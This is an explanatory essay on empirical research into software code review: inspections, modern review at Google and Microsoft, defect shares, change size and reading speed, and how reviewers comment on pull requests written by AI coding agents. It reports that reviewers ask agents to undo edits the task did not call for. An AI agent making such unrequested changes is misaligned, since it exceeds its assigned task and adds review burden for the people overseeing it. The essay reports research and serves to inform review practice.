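# Code review before AI: what the research found and what carries over to agent-written changes

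## What code review is and how researchers measure it

In code review, developers read a colleague's edits to a program before those edits are merged into the project's shared code. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks about anything unclear, and then approves the edits or sends them back for more work. A set of edits proposed for merging together is a change. It is called a changelist at Google, a diff at Meta and a pull request on GitHub, a site where developers host and share code. Google requires review for changes to its main codebase, and *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reported that about 20,000 were merged on an average workday.

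Researchers have measured code review for about fifty years, first as a formal meeting and later as something developers do at their own desks between other tasks. Nearly all of that research concerns code written by people. AI coding agents, programs that write, run and edit code from instructions in ordinary language, can now submit changes to the same reviewers, so it helps to know what the older results were based on.

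### From the inspection meeting to the pull request

Formal code review came from IBM, where Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a staged group reading of finished work, which he called an inspection. Fagan had started out in hardware, where a mistake cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts and making the batch again, as he recalled in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002). He wanted software teams to find errors just as early.

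An inspection had five stages. An overview introduced the team to the design, though Fagan thought code inspections could skip it. Each participant then studied the documents alone, along with a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections. At the meeting, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others asked questions. The programmer then fixed the errors, and in the follow-up the moderator checked that every issue was resolved. If the fixes changed more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspected all of it again.

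Fagan recommended four people with fixed roles: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, plus the designer, the coder and a tester. He capped sessions at two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. The team pursued a question only until someone recognised an error. The moderator noted its type and severity, and the group moved on without looking for a solution. Fagan kept inspections separate from walk-throughs, in which the owner of the material leads and people may discuss alternatives. He later wrote that adding even one more objective to an inspection made it noticeably worse at finding defects.

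Fagan also defined error detection efficiency as the number of errors an inspection finds divided by all the errors in the product before the inspection. Because that total is hard to know, he approximated it for one COBOL program at the insurer Aetna by adding up the errors found in inspections, later testing and six months of use. The total came to 46 per thousand statements, of which the inspections had caught 38, or 82 percent. The result comes from a single program of 4,439 statements written by two programmers, and the total leaves out any errors still undiscovered after six months of use.

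Inspections never became universal. Managers feared for their schedules because, by Fagan's own account, inspections take 20 to 30 percent of the effort in the first half of development, though he argued that teams more than recover it later. Inspections also require everyone to be in the same room.

Open-source developers rarely meet, so they reviewed code by email. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) classified the review policies of 25 projects and mined the email archives of six large ones. A developer emails a patch, a text listing the lines added and removed, to the project's mailing list. Anyone interested replies, quoting the doubtful lines and typing objections underneath. The developer revises the patch, and eventually someone with the right to do so commits it (adds it to the shared code). Rigby and colleagues call this review-then-commit.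 The Apache web server project also used commit-then-review, which let trusted developers commit first and expected the core developers to read the result afterwards. Apache had a lazy variant too, in which silence for a stated period counted as approval. Linux allowed only review-then-commit. The maintainer of each part had to approve a patch, which then travelled up a "chain-of-trust" to the project's head.

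*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) described Apache's reviewers as a "potentially large, but actually small, group of self-selected experts". Reviewers who select themselves can also decline to review a patch. In the 2014 sample, 44 percent of Linux patches drew no reply, and open-source developers told interviewers that they would rather ignore a patch than rush through it.

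Review tools then automated the record-keeping. They all show the old and new code together and let reviewers comment on particular lines, but they differ in how a change reaches the shared code. Microsoft's CodeFlow tracks who has signed off and who is still reviewing, but it lets authors merge without approval. Gerrit, which Google engineers built as an open-source version of the company's internal practice, blocks a change until an authorised person approves it and a check confirms that it does not break the build. Phabricator, from Facebook (now Meta), lets a reviewer take over a change and commit it. On GitHub, the author edits a separate copy of the project, called a fork, and then opens a pull request that anyone who can see the project can read.

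This practice is usually called modern code review. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, trace the term to Jason Cohen, whose company sold a review tool. Sadowski and colleagues define it as review that is informal, tool-based, asynchronous (author and reviewer need not be present at the same time), and concerned with individual changes.

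### One change, step by step

Suppose a developer at Google corrects a date calculation in a billing program. She edits the code, adds a test and creates a change. Before anyone else sees the change, she previews it in Critique, Google's internal review tool, where automatic analysers have already attached comments. These appear in a different colour from human comments and might flag a style error or an unused variable. Google also runs style checks and the relevant tests before a change can enter the codebase, and a failure blocks the change unless she explicitly overrides the check.

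Next she needs a reviewer. Critique suggests the smallest set of people whose approval would cover all the files, favouring those who recently edited or reviewed them. Google requires a code owner, a person responsible for certain files, to approve changes to them. It also requires someone to vouch that the code follows the conventions of its language, which Google calls readability. Authors often hold one or both of these permissions for the files they change, so one reviewer is usually enough.

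The reviewer reads the change and drafts comments. An unresolved comment, such as a question about how the code handles 29 February, requires the author to act, while a resolved one is optional or informative. The author either edits the code and uploads a new snapshot or replies with an explanation, and the reviewer can compare any two snapshots to see what changed. When no unresolved comments remain, the reviewer marks the change LGTM ("looks good to me") and the author commits it. According to Sadowski and colleagues, more than 80 percent of changes at Google go through at most one round of resolving comments, and most receive no comment beyond the approval.

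### Two studies of review at scale

Much of what we know about how modern code review works day to day comes from two studies. In one, Peter Rigby and Christian Bird (2013) asked whether very different organisations had ended up reviewing code in the same way. They took records from three Microsoft products (Bing, Office and SQL Server), from Android and Chromium OS, which Google leads, and from the chipmaker AMD. They compared these with Rigby's earlier data on six open-source projects and with 88 formal inspections from a compiler project at Lucent in 1994 and 1995. The Microsoft records alone covered about 278,000 reviews. Rigby and Bird measured how long reviews took, how large the changes were, how many people took part and how much they discussed, excluding reviews with no reviewer activity.

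Their conjecture was that if separate organisations had drifted towards the same practices, those practices probably work. They named five:

1. Review follows a lightweight, flexible process.
2. Reviews happen early (before the change enters the shared code), quickly and frequently.
3. Changes are small.
4. Two reviewers find an optimal number of defects.
5. Review has gone from an activity for finding defects to one in which a group solves problems.

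The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because a habit can also spread through convenience or because organisations copy one another (Gerrit reproduces Google's own practice). The new data also don't fully support the fourth practice. None of the modern projects kept a usable count of defects, so Rigby and Bird relied on the numbers of participants and comments, and on older experiments with inspections.

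Sadowski and colleagues studied a single company, Google, in depth. They interviewed 12 employees who had been there between one month and ten years. They also sent a questionnaire to 98 engineers about a change each had recently submitted, and 44 replied. Finally, they analysed Critique's logs for about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016, involving more than 25,000 authors and reviewers. They counted only people who approved a change as reviewers, whereas Rigby and Bird counted everyone who took part, so the two studies' reviewer numbers are not exactly comparable. They also excluded changes that had not been committed by the time of the study, so the data leave out any change that a reviewer persuaded its author to abandon.

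### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the research relies on repository mining, which means extracting the records that mailing lists, review tools and version control systems keep. Davila and Nunes surveyed 139 papers published up to 2019. Of the 48 that analysed review outcomes, 41 used open-source data, five used company data and two used experiments. Most findings about review outcomes therefore come from open-source projects, and mostly successful ones.

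Mining review records lets researchers study many reviews, and it captures what people did rather than what they remember doing. But the records don't include the defects that everyone missed, so researchers can't count all the defects, as Fagan's denominator requires. The number of defects found is also uncertain. AMD's tool had a field for recording defects, and reviewers left it empty in 87 percent of reviews, although they had been discussing and fixing problems. Rigby and Bird suggested two proxies. The number of comments is roughly an upper bound, because several comments may concern one defect, and the number of times an author resubmits the change is a lower bound, because one revision may fix several. Rigby and colleagues counted the places where a reviewer had interrupted the quoted code to write something, and called these issues, which include questions and false alarms. A reviewer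 who reads a patch carefully and finds nothing sends no email, so the study misses that reviewer.

Some researchers therefore look outside the review, typically at post-release defects, which are defects reported and fixed after the software has shipped. Rigby and Bird noticed that people at Microsoft sometimes invited extra reviewers when they thought a change was risky. If that is common, risk is a confound, because it can lead to both heavy review and many defects even when the review doesn't affect the defects.

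Surveys and interviews can reveal motives and frustrations that logs don't record. Davila and Nunes found 18 studies of practitioners' perceptions, 13 of which used questionnaires. The answers depend on who volunteers, how well they remember, and how much they want to look like good colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues tried to limit the memory problem by asking about one recent change. All 44 respondents agreed that review at Google was valuable, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. These results are compatible, but neither shows how many bugs review missed. The researchers also conducted 12 interviews, from which they could report which themes came up but not how common each was.

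In a seeded-defect experiment, the researcher plants known defects in a piece of code and gives it to reviewers. Because the number of planted defects is known, the researcher can calculate the share that reviewers miss. The setting is less realistic than ordinary review. Participants usually read unfamiliar code by an author they will never meet, nothing ships as a result, and they know that someone is watching. Being watched can change how people work, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Fagan was concerned about this effect, so for his productivity study he drew a control sample at random from ordinary work, after inspections had become routine. Seeded-defect experiments are also limited to the defects a researcher thought to plant, and a single session cannot show what a reviewer or an author learns over a year.

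### What the older studies took for granted

These studies looked at people reviewing code written by other people, and Sadowski and colleagues excluded changes made by automated processes. Because people wrote the code, researchers could leave five conditions unstated. An agent-written change, one whose code an AI coding agent produced, may break any of these conditions, and later sections test them against evidence from 2025 and 2026.

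1. The author understands the change and can explain it. In Critique an author can settle a comment with a reply alone, which only works if the reply reflects real knowledge of the code. Davila and Nunes found that understanding a change and its purpose is the main difficulty reviewers report, and the author is the obvious person to ask.
2. The author learns from comments. Fagan observed that programmers usually improved within the same project once inspections had shown them which errors they were prone to. He insisted that managers never use the results for appraisal.
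3. Writing a change costs the author effort. This limits how much code arrives for review. The median developer at Google wrote about three changes a week and reviewed about four, a balance that would not survive a large drop in the cost of writing.
4. The reviewer is a different person from the author. Rigby and colleagues did not count a patch as reviewed unless somebody else had replied to it. When an agent writes the code, the invoking developer, the person who set the agent its task, may be the only human who reads it, and whether that person is the author or the reviewer is not obvious.
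5. The author is accountable and has a working relationship with the reviewer. Linux's chain of trust depends on this. So did practice at FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, whose developers told interviewers that they responded only to contributors who knew what they were doing.

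## What reviewers find and what they miss

Most developers say that finding defects is one of their main reasons for reviewing code, but most of their review comments are about something else. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, measured this gap at Microsoft, and researchers elsewhere have found similar proportions. It is harder to judge the value of review from these results, because nearly all of these researchers counted what reviewers wrote and few could count what reviewers missed.

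### What Microsoft's reviewers wanted and what they wrote

Bacchelli and Bird contacted 100 randomly chosen people who had each signed off on between 50 and 250 reviews. Seventeen of them, from 16 product teams, let an observer watch them review a change and then interview them. The observer asked to be treated as a newcomer to the team, which got most of them to think aloud. Bacchelli and Bird then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They also drew 200 discussion threads at random from CodeFlow's records, printed each of the 570 comments on a card with its thread, and grouped the cards without predefined categories.

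Finding defects was the most common first-choice motive among both the programmers and the managers (44 percent each). Code improvement, which covers things like readability and consistency but not correctness, came next, with 39 percent of programmers and 31 percent of managers. Finding a better solution came first for 17 percent of programmers, and smaller groups chose sharing knowledge, awareness or ownership within the team. The programmers' first-choice counts for the six motives add up to 1,066, although only 873 programmers answered, so either some respondents put several motives first or the counts contain an error. The order of the motives is probably more reliable than the exact shares.

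The largest group of comments, 165 (29 percent), suggested code improvements, split fairly evenly among better coding practices, unnecessary code and readability. Defects came fourth out of nine categories, with 78 comments (14 percent). Of these, 65 concerned logic, such as a wrong expression in an "if" condition, six concerned high-level problems, five security and three the handling of exceptions (errors that interrupt a running program). Those four counts add up to 79, so one of the figures is off by one. Managers and programmers hoped that reviewers would catch design problems, but the defects reviewers caught were mostly overlooked corner cases and similar slips.

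### Why so few comments concern defects

Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers often miss deeper problems because they don't understand the change well enough. Their interviewees said understanding was the main difficulty in reviewing, and one tester said it took up most of the time. Questions about what a change did and why, along with the answers, were the second most common category of comment. Programmers surveyed said that finding defects required the most understanding, followed by suggesting alternative solutions. They rated code improvement well below both, since a reviewer can see that a variable has a confusing name without knowing what the program is for. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security or data-model problems in the same code.

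Reviewers coped by reading the author's description, trying to run the code, sending emails and, 20 to 40 percent of the time, talking to the author in person. CodeFlow kept no record of those conversations, so the 14 percent excludes any defects raised in them.

Bacchelli and Bird also considered whether their sample was too small, or whether developers submit code with few real defects and many small things to tidy up. They rejected both explanations because the comments, interviews and survey answers agreed. That agreement is better evidence against the first explanation than the second. Developers who test a change before review have already removed many of the defects that are easy to trigger, so even a reviewer who understood the change perfectly might find more to tidy than to fix. The interviews are good evidence that reviewers struggle, but they can't show how many defects those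 reviewers missed. Without that number, we can't tell whether reviewers found few defects because they struggled or because there were few to find.

### Similar proportions in other companies and projects

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 findings from company and student code reviews. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering design software, recording audio and taking notes. The researchers also collected the logs of 23 reviews by students on a software quality course. About 75 percent of the findings did not affect the software's visible behavior.

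Mäntylä and Lassenius called a finding a functional defect if it might cause a failure when the code runs. They called it an evolvability defect (a maintainability issue) if it made the code harder to understand or modify, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. When Mäntylä was unsure and couldn't ask the code's author, he counted the finding as functional, which could only lower the 75 percent share of evolvability defects. Lassenius separately classified 95 of the defects and agreed with him on 82 percent.

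Only about 10 percent of the maintainability issues concerned layout, and a formatting tool could fix most of those. In the company's reviews, 55 percent concerned structure, such as functionality in the wrong module, duplicated code, or hand-written code that repeated something the project already had. Roughly a third concerned names, comments and other documentation. Problems like these slow down later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues on two systems that did the same thing, one better structured than the other. Developers took 28 percent longer to add functionality to the worse one and 36 percent longer to fix its errors.

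Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, studied which problems get fixed during review, since a comment may not lead to a change. They examined more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that reviewed it as claimed. These were ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. They compared the code that authors first submitted with the code that the projects accepted, and classified over 1,400 edits made in between. Between 10 and 22 percent of the edits were not prompted by a review comment, and authors discarded 7 to 35 percent of the comments, so counting comments would have given somewhat different results. The ratio of maintainability to functional edits was still 75 to 25.

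Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) wrote in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that at least half of reviewers' comments at Microsoft concerned long-term maintainability, while about 15 percent indicated a possible defect and even fewer a defect that should block the change. Greiler has also said in *Communications of the ACM* that only a very small percentage of the comments her team studied were about bugs. However, the 2015 paper is a two-page summary of a conference talk, and it doesn't give the number of comments or explain how the team classified them.

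These studies divide by different totals, because some include questions and false alarms and others don't. The last column of the table makes them comparable by counting only functional and maintainability items.

| Study | What the researchers classified | Functional | Maintainability | Functional share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | 388 findings | about 20% | over 70% | 23% |
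| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | 371 findings | 13% | over 70% | 15% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | 570 comments | 14% | 29% | 32% |
| Beller and colleagues | over 1,400 edits | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | comments, number not given | about 15% | at least 50% | at most 23% |

The five rows agree well, but the studies behind them are not fully independent. Two come from Microsoft, Bacchelli worked on two, and Beller and colleagues adapted Mäntylä and Lassenius's categories. The proportion also depends on what happened before the review. Mäntylä and Lassenius found a higher share of functional defects in an older experiment where the code had passed only a minimal set of tests, and thought the light testing was the likely reason.

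### Why inspections appear to do so much better

The inspections that Fagan described at Aetna caught 82 percent of the known errors. Boehm and Basili, whom Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, say that reviews in general catch 60 percent of a product's defects. Compared with these figures, 14 or 15 percent looks like a steep drop.

Fagan's 82 percent and Bacchelli and Bird's 14 percent aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of comments. Even if a team caught every defect in a change, only 14 percent of its comments might be about defects, because the rest could be suggestions about names and structure.

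Several other differences make comparison difficult. Some researchers count a defect only if the program fails, some count any incorrect code, and some count anything the review team wants to improve. In some studies, people reviewed code before compiling it (translating it into a form the machine can run) and found many syntax errors that a modern author never sends to a reviewer. Modern reviewers also suggest alternative solutions, which Fagan kept out of his meetings.

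When researchers sorted the findings of formal inspections by type, the proportions were similar to those in modern review. Siy and Votta, as cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius, studied 130 inspection sessions and found that 18 percent of the findings were functional defects, 60 percent were maintainability issues and 22 percent were false alarms. Without the false alarms, the functional share is 23 percent, the same as in the company that Mäntylä observed. A report by O'Neill on more than 3,000 inspections found that 85 percent of the defects did not affect execution, although Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that it describes its methods only vaguely. Much of the apparent gap between inspection and modern review therefore comes from how the figures are calculated. Modern reviewers may still miss more than Fagan's teams did, since they spend less time and often work alone, but comment counts can't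 show whether they do.

### From a share of comments to a detection rate

If 14 percent of review comments concern defects and the median review draws three or four comments, a reviewer would point out about one defect in every two reviews. Most of those would be small logic errors. The rate is probably lower at Google, because most changes there receive no comment beyond the approval.

The 14 percent estimate is rough because Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments. If a reviewer writes "this crashes when the list is empty" and the author fixes it without replying, the sample leaves that comment out. It also leaves out a one-line request to rename a variable that gets no reply. Nobody knows which kind of short thread is more common, so the true share could be higher or lower. Counting comments also exaggerates the number of separate defects, since the threads averaged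 nearly three comments and several of them may concern the same fault.

Even an exact share of defect comments would not be a detection rate of the kind that Fagan estimated. Suppose a change has two functional defects. One reviewer writes ten comments, one of them about a defect, and a second reviewer writes a single comment about the same defect. Their shares are 10 percent and 100 percent, but each found one defect out of two. If the team then installs a formatting tool and the first reviewer stops commenting on layout, that reviewer's share rises without any more defects being caught. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, makes this objection to Czerwonka and colleagues, whose 15 percent figure is consistent with reviewers catching nearly all defects or hardly any.

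To measure detection rates, researchers have used code with known defects. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have scored better because they were more willing to report a problem.

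Edmundson and colleagues' experiment gives direct evidence that reviewers miss defects, which the Microsoft data cannot. Bacchelli and Bird found five comments on security among 570, which could mean either that security flaws were rare or that reviewers overlooked them. However, the experiment was artificial, as such experiments usually are, and its reviewers were looking for a type of flaw that many developers have no training in. The results make it hard to believe that one reviewer will reliably find everything, but the miss rate can't be carried over to everyday review.

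Mäntylä and Lassenius cite five studies that compared code review with testing and counted only functional defects. Neither method was consistently better. They argue that review may be better overall because reviewers also find maintainability issues, which tests can't find. They add that nobody has shown that their ratios of three to five maintainability issues per functional defect apply to those earlier studies.

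### Whether a few catches repay the effort

Finding defects can justify review even if few comments are about defects, because a single bad defect can take more time to deal with than a great many reviews. Suppose a review takes an hour, and one review in 40 catches a defect that would otherwise have taken 60 hours to fix and apologize for. Each hour of review then saves an hour and a half on average, regardless of what share of the comments are about defects.

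Small logic errors, including the corner cases that fill Bacchelli and Bird's defect category, can also be expensive. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites internal reports from a company with nearly 400 million daily users. In 2022, 30 percent of the company's severe incidents, defined as those with losses above $350,000, stemmed from low-level faults that it attributed to inadequate review.

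Those figures count only failures of review, though, and after an incident it is easy to decide that a reviewer should have noticed the fault. To judge whether review is worth the time, the company would also need to know how many similar faults its reviewers stopped, and how many of those a test would have caught with less effort. The time spent on review is easier to see. Czerwonka and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and review also interrupts their own work. They complain that teams apply review to every change in the same way without asking where it does the most good, but they don't propose giving it up.

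The evidence that review reduces the number of defects reaching users is disputed. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, found that statistical models without any measures of review explained post-release defects as well as models that included them, or better. The argument that review is worthwhile because it catches rare, costly defects is therefore plausible, but so far it rests on assumed numbers. The argument that review makes code easier to maintain has firmer support, at least for software that people will keep modifying for years.

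### Comments on agent-written changes

If reviewers of human-written code comment mostly on maintainability, the next question is whether code written by AI agents draws the same mix of comments. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) provides the largest classification of review comments discussed here. It covers 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). The sample includes only projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Haider and Zimmermann used topic-modelling software and ChatGPT to group the comments' vocabulary into 12 themes, then had a smaller language model, Gemma 3, assign one theme to each comment.

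Functional correctness, logic and feature development form the largest theme, with 38.5 percent of comments. Restructuring and simplification follow with 14 percent, documentation with 11.4 percent, style with 10.3 percent and requests to undo something with 10 percent. Testing accounts for a little over 5 percent and security for 2.9 percent.

The 38.5 percent theme is much broader than a defect category, so comparing it with Microsoft's 14 percent does not show that reviewers find nearly three times as many defects in agents' code. Its typical words include "pattern", "approach" and "helper", so it takes in suggestions that Bacchelli and Bird would have filed under alternative solutions or code improvements. The same breadth inflates the functional share of functional and maintainability comments, which would be 52 percent, well above anything in the table, if restructuring, documentation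 and style counted as maintainability. Haider and Zimmermann also left out a separate category for fixes, because a fix may concern security, style or testing, so some genuine defects fall under other themes. They did not classify comments on human-written pull requests by the same method, which would be needed to tell whether reviewers find more defects in agents' code.

The labels are also noisy. On a test set of 571 comments, the model's label matched the human one 79 percent of the time, and one of the two researchers did most of the human labelling. An error rate of about one in five matters little for a large theme like restructuring but a lot for small ones. For example, Haider and Zimmermann report that testing came up in 6.5 percent of comments on rejected pull requests and 5.4 percent of comments on accepted ones. The difference is statistically significant on their test, but it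 is small compared with the labelling error, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Another problem is that Haider and Zimmermann describe no step for removing comments by automated reviewers, which are common on agent-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) for the finding that automated agents account for a substantial portion of the review activity on such pull requests. The balance seems to vary by agent. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), human comments outnumber bot comments for most agents, but the two are close for Copilot. The 12 themes therefore partly describe what automated reviewers tend to write, and the older studies have no comparable comments.

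Reviewers sometimes ask agents to undo something, and Haider and Zimmermann link these requests to edits that the task did not call for. They found the requests somewhat more often on rejected pull requests, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Reviewers also point agents towards existing code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 percent named existing code outside the change. One reviewer's entire comment was an instruction to use a particular utility function in a file that the agent had not touched. A reviewer who looks only at the edited lines will not see this sort of problem. Mäntylä and Lassenius had a category for it and noted that finding it takes good knowledge of the development environment.

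Bacchelli and Bird's argument about understanding suggests that agent-written changes may be harder to review. Their reviewers filled gaps in their understanding by asking the author, often in person. When an agent wrote the code, the developer who invoked it may not know why it took a particular approach. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their effort in reviewing an AI-written pull request would depend on whether it came with a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions. If those are missing, reviewers will probably ask more questions and find fewer deep defects. Haider and Zimmermann's themes have no category for questions, so their data can't test this prediction.

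The number of comments isn't conclusive either. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, with the largest difference for Devin. More comments could mean more defects, more confusion or more bots. An average also doesn't show how many pull requests drew no comments. Haider and Zimmermann's 3,177 pull requests came from a collection of 33,596, so fewer than one in ten had any inline comments to classify. *A Task-Level Evaluation* found no recorded review comments on 90.6 percent of the pull requests it covered. As with emailed patches, someone may have read the code without leaving a recorded comment.

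## How change size and reading speed affect detection

Because ordinary review records leave out the defects that reviewers missed, most advice on how much code to review at once, and how fast, rests on two ratios that researchers can calculate without knowing the total:

- defect density = (defects found ÷ lines reviewed) × 1,000
- reading rate = lines reviewed ÷ hours spent reviewing

If a reviewer spends 45 minutes on 300 lines and finds six defects, the defect density is 20 per thousand lines and the reading rate is 400 lines an hour. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1,000 gives eight defects found per hour. A high density can mean that the reviewer read well or that the code had many defects, so it measures reviewing skill only when the code being compared is about equally faulty.

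### The Cisco study

The best-known limits on size and speed come from a study at Cisco that Jason Cohen, the founder of SmartBear, published in his book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). For ten months, 50 developers on Cisco's MeetingPlace teleconferencing software reviewed every change before it entered the shared code, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. SmartBear had a commercial interest in the result because the developers used its review tool, Code Collaborator. It also analysed the data itself.

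The tool recorded the size and duration of each review and let reviewers log defects. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's blog post on the book's chapter about the study, the analysts did not fully trust the logs, so they read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. A clearer variable name counted as much as a fix for a crash, and if Cisco's reviewers resembled those at Microsoft, most of the defects were maintainability issues. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. Reviewers found none in 61 percent of the reviews, and the rest had 10 to 130 per thousand lines.

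Defect density fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own summary on AgileConnection, calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. A white paper on SmartBear's website puts the density at almost zero above 400 lines. The 3.2 million lines average 1,280 per review, more than three times the maximum, so the data must include some very large reviews.

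Reading speed had a similar effect. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer than average in 87 percent of cases. However, reviewers found no defects in 61 percent of all the reviews, which put those reviews below average too, so the 87 percent should be compared with at least 61 percent rather than 50.

SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Its article gets the one-hour figure by dividing its size limit of 400 lines by its speed limit of 400 lines an hour, then treats the figure's agreement with other research on concentration as support for the whole study. Conley, however, reports a separate finding that reviewers became much less effective after about an hour. Fagan limited inspection meetings to two hours because of a similar observation.

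In about 15 percent of the reviews, the code's author had annotated the change before review, and reviewers found almost no defects in these changes. Perhaps the authors caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, or perhaps the explanations led reviewers to check only what the author had pointed out. SmartBear's analysts settled on the first explanation because, in the annotated reviews they looked through, reviewers argued with the notes and asked about other parts of the code. Conley found the second more convincing and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, a figure the chapter did not report.

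### Why density falls with size

Defect density is the number of defects found divided by the size of the change, so it can fall as changes grow even if the reviewer concentrates just as well. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour, the rate SmartBear tells teams to expect, and spends 20 minutes on every change regardless of its length. She finds five defects each time, as long as the change contains that many.

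| Lines in the change | Reading rate (lines per hour) | Defects found | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 5 | 50 |
| 200 | 600 | 5 | 25 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 1,600 | 4,800 | 5 | 3.1 |

SmartBear's curve is steep at first and nearly flat after 400 lines. The reviewer misses more defects in longer changes if those changes contain more defects, but only because she spends less time on each line.

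It isn't clear that Cisco's reviewers behaved this way. SmartBear reported that 94 percent of reviews yielded fewer than 20 defects an hour regardless of size, which fits the table. But its analysts saw no clear relationship between the size of a change and reading speed, whereas in the table speed rises with size. Density equals defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if neither rate depended on size, density couldn't either. At least one of those two findings, or the finding that density falls with size, must be weaker than it appears. A few small reviews could account for much of the fall, since a single defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 per thousand lines, and the analysts found unusually high hourly rates only among reviews of fewer than about 175 lines.

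The right response for a team depends on the explanation. If long changes tire or confuse reviewers, splitting them helps even when total reading time stays the same. If detection depends on time per line, splitting helps only when it leads reviewers to read for longer.

The results on speed have a different weakness, because the reviewers chose how fast to read. A conscientious reviewer may read slowly and also know more about the code. Reviewers also have to stop and write down each defect, so a review can be slow because the reviewer found many. A team that forces its hasty reviewers to slow down might therefore gain much less than these results would lead it to expect.

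### Programmers who logged their own defects

Independent evidence comes from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers complete ten assignments and record their time and defects at each stage. They review their own designs and code before compiling and testing. Because they also log defects found later, researchers can estimate what share of the defects present a review removed. This measure, called defect removal effectiveness, is closer to Fagan's than to SmartBear's, and it isn't divided by lines of code.

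Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs from the course, one of 371 and one of 246. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after controlling for developer ability and other features of the process. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

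Paulk's doctoral thesis, which used data from the same course, gives an idea of how large the effect is. In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), he fitted this regression to code reviews of 616 programs in the language C and 330 in C++:

effectiveness = b₀ + b₁ × programmer ability + b₂ × program size + b₃ × coding time + b₄ × review time

Coding and review time are in hours per thousand lines, and ability is the programmer's average quality on the first three assignments. The estimates of b₄ ranged from 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the language and whether he excluded outliers. Slowing down from 400 to 200 lines an hour raises the review time from 2.5 to 5 hours per thousand lines, so the equation predicts the review will catch another 5 to 10 percent of the defects present. Program size had no significant effect once the other variables were in the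 equation. The model explained only 8 to 10 percent of the variation, and much of the rest came from differences between people and programs.

Paulk then split the code reviews at 200 lines an hour, a limit the course had recommended in advance. Reviews above that speed removed 42 to 44 percent of the defects, and those below it removed 52 to 55 percent. Slower was generally better, but Paulk saw no speed at which performance suddenly improved, so any particular limit, including SmartBear's 450, is somewhat arbitrary.

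The programmers in the course were reading their own code, which they understood and may have been inclined to trust. Data on team inspections are less clear. Paulk examined 162 Fagan-style code inspections from a project that had maintained a high-reliability system for years. Program size, preparation time, inspection speed and the number of inspectors had no significant effect. The 31 inspections that went faster than the recommended 250 lines an hour removed 72 percent of the defects, compared with 61 percent for the others, a difference that could be chance. Paulk suggested that the project had so many other quality checks that a lapse in one did little harm. This would explain why few defects reached users, but it is a weaker explanation for why the fast inspections caught as large a share of defects as the slow ones. The teams may have gone faster through code they found easy.

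Results from a smaller project that Paulk studied, with five programmers and 15 modules, fit the usual advice better. Slower reading was associated with higher effectiveness in individual design reviews, individual code reviews and team design inspections, but the association was not significant in team code inspections. Program size again had no significant effect.

### Small changes and split changes

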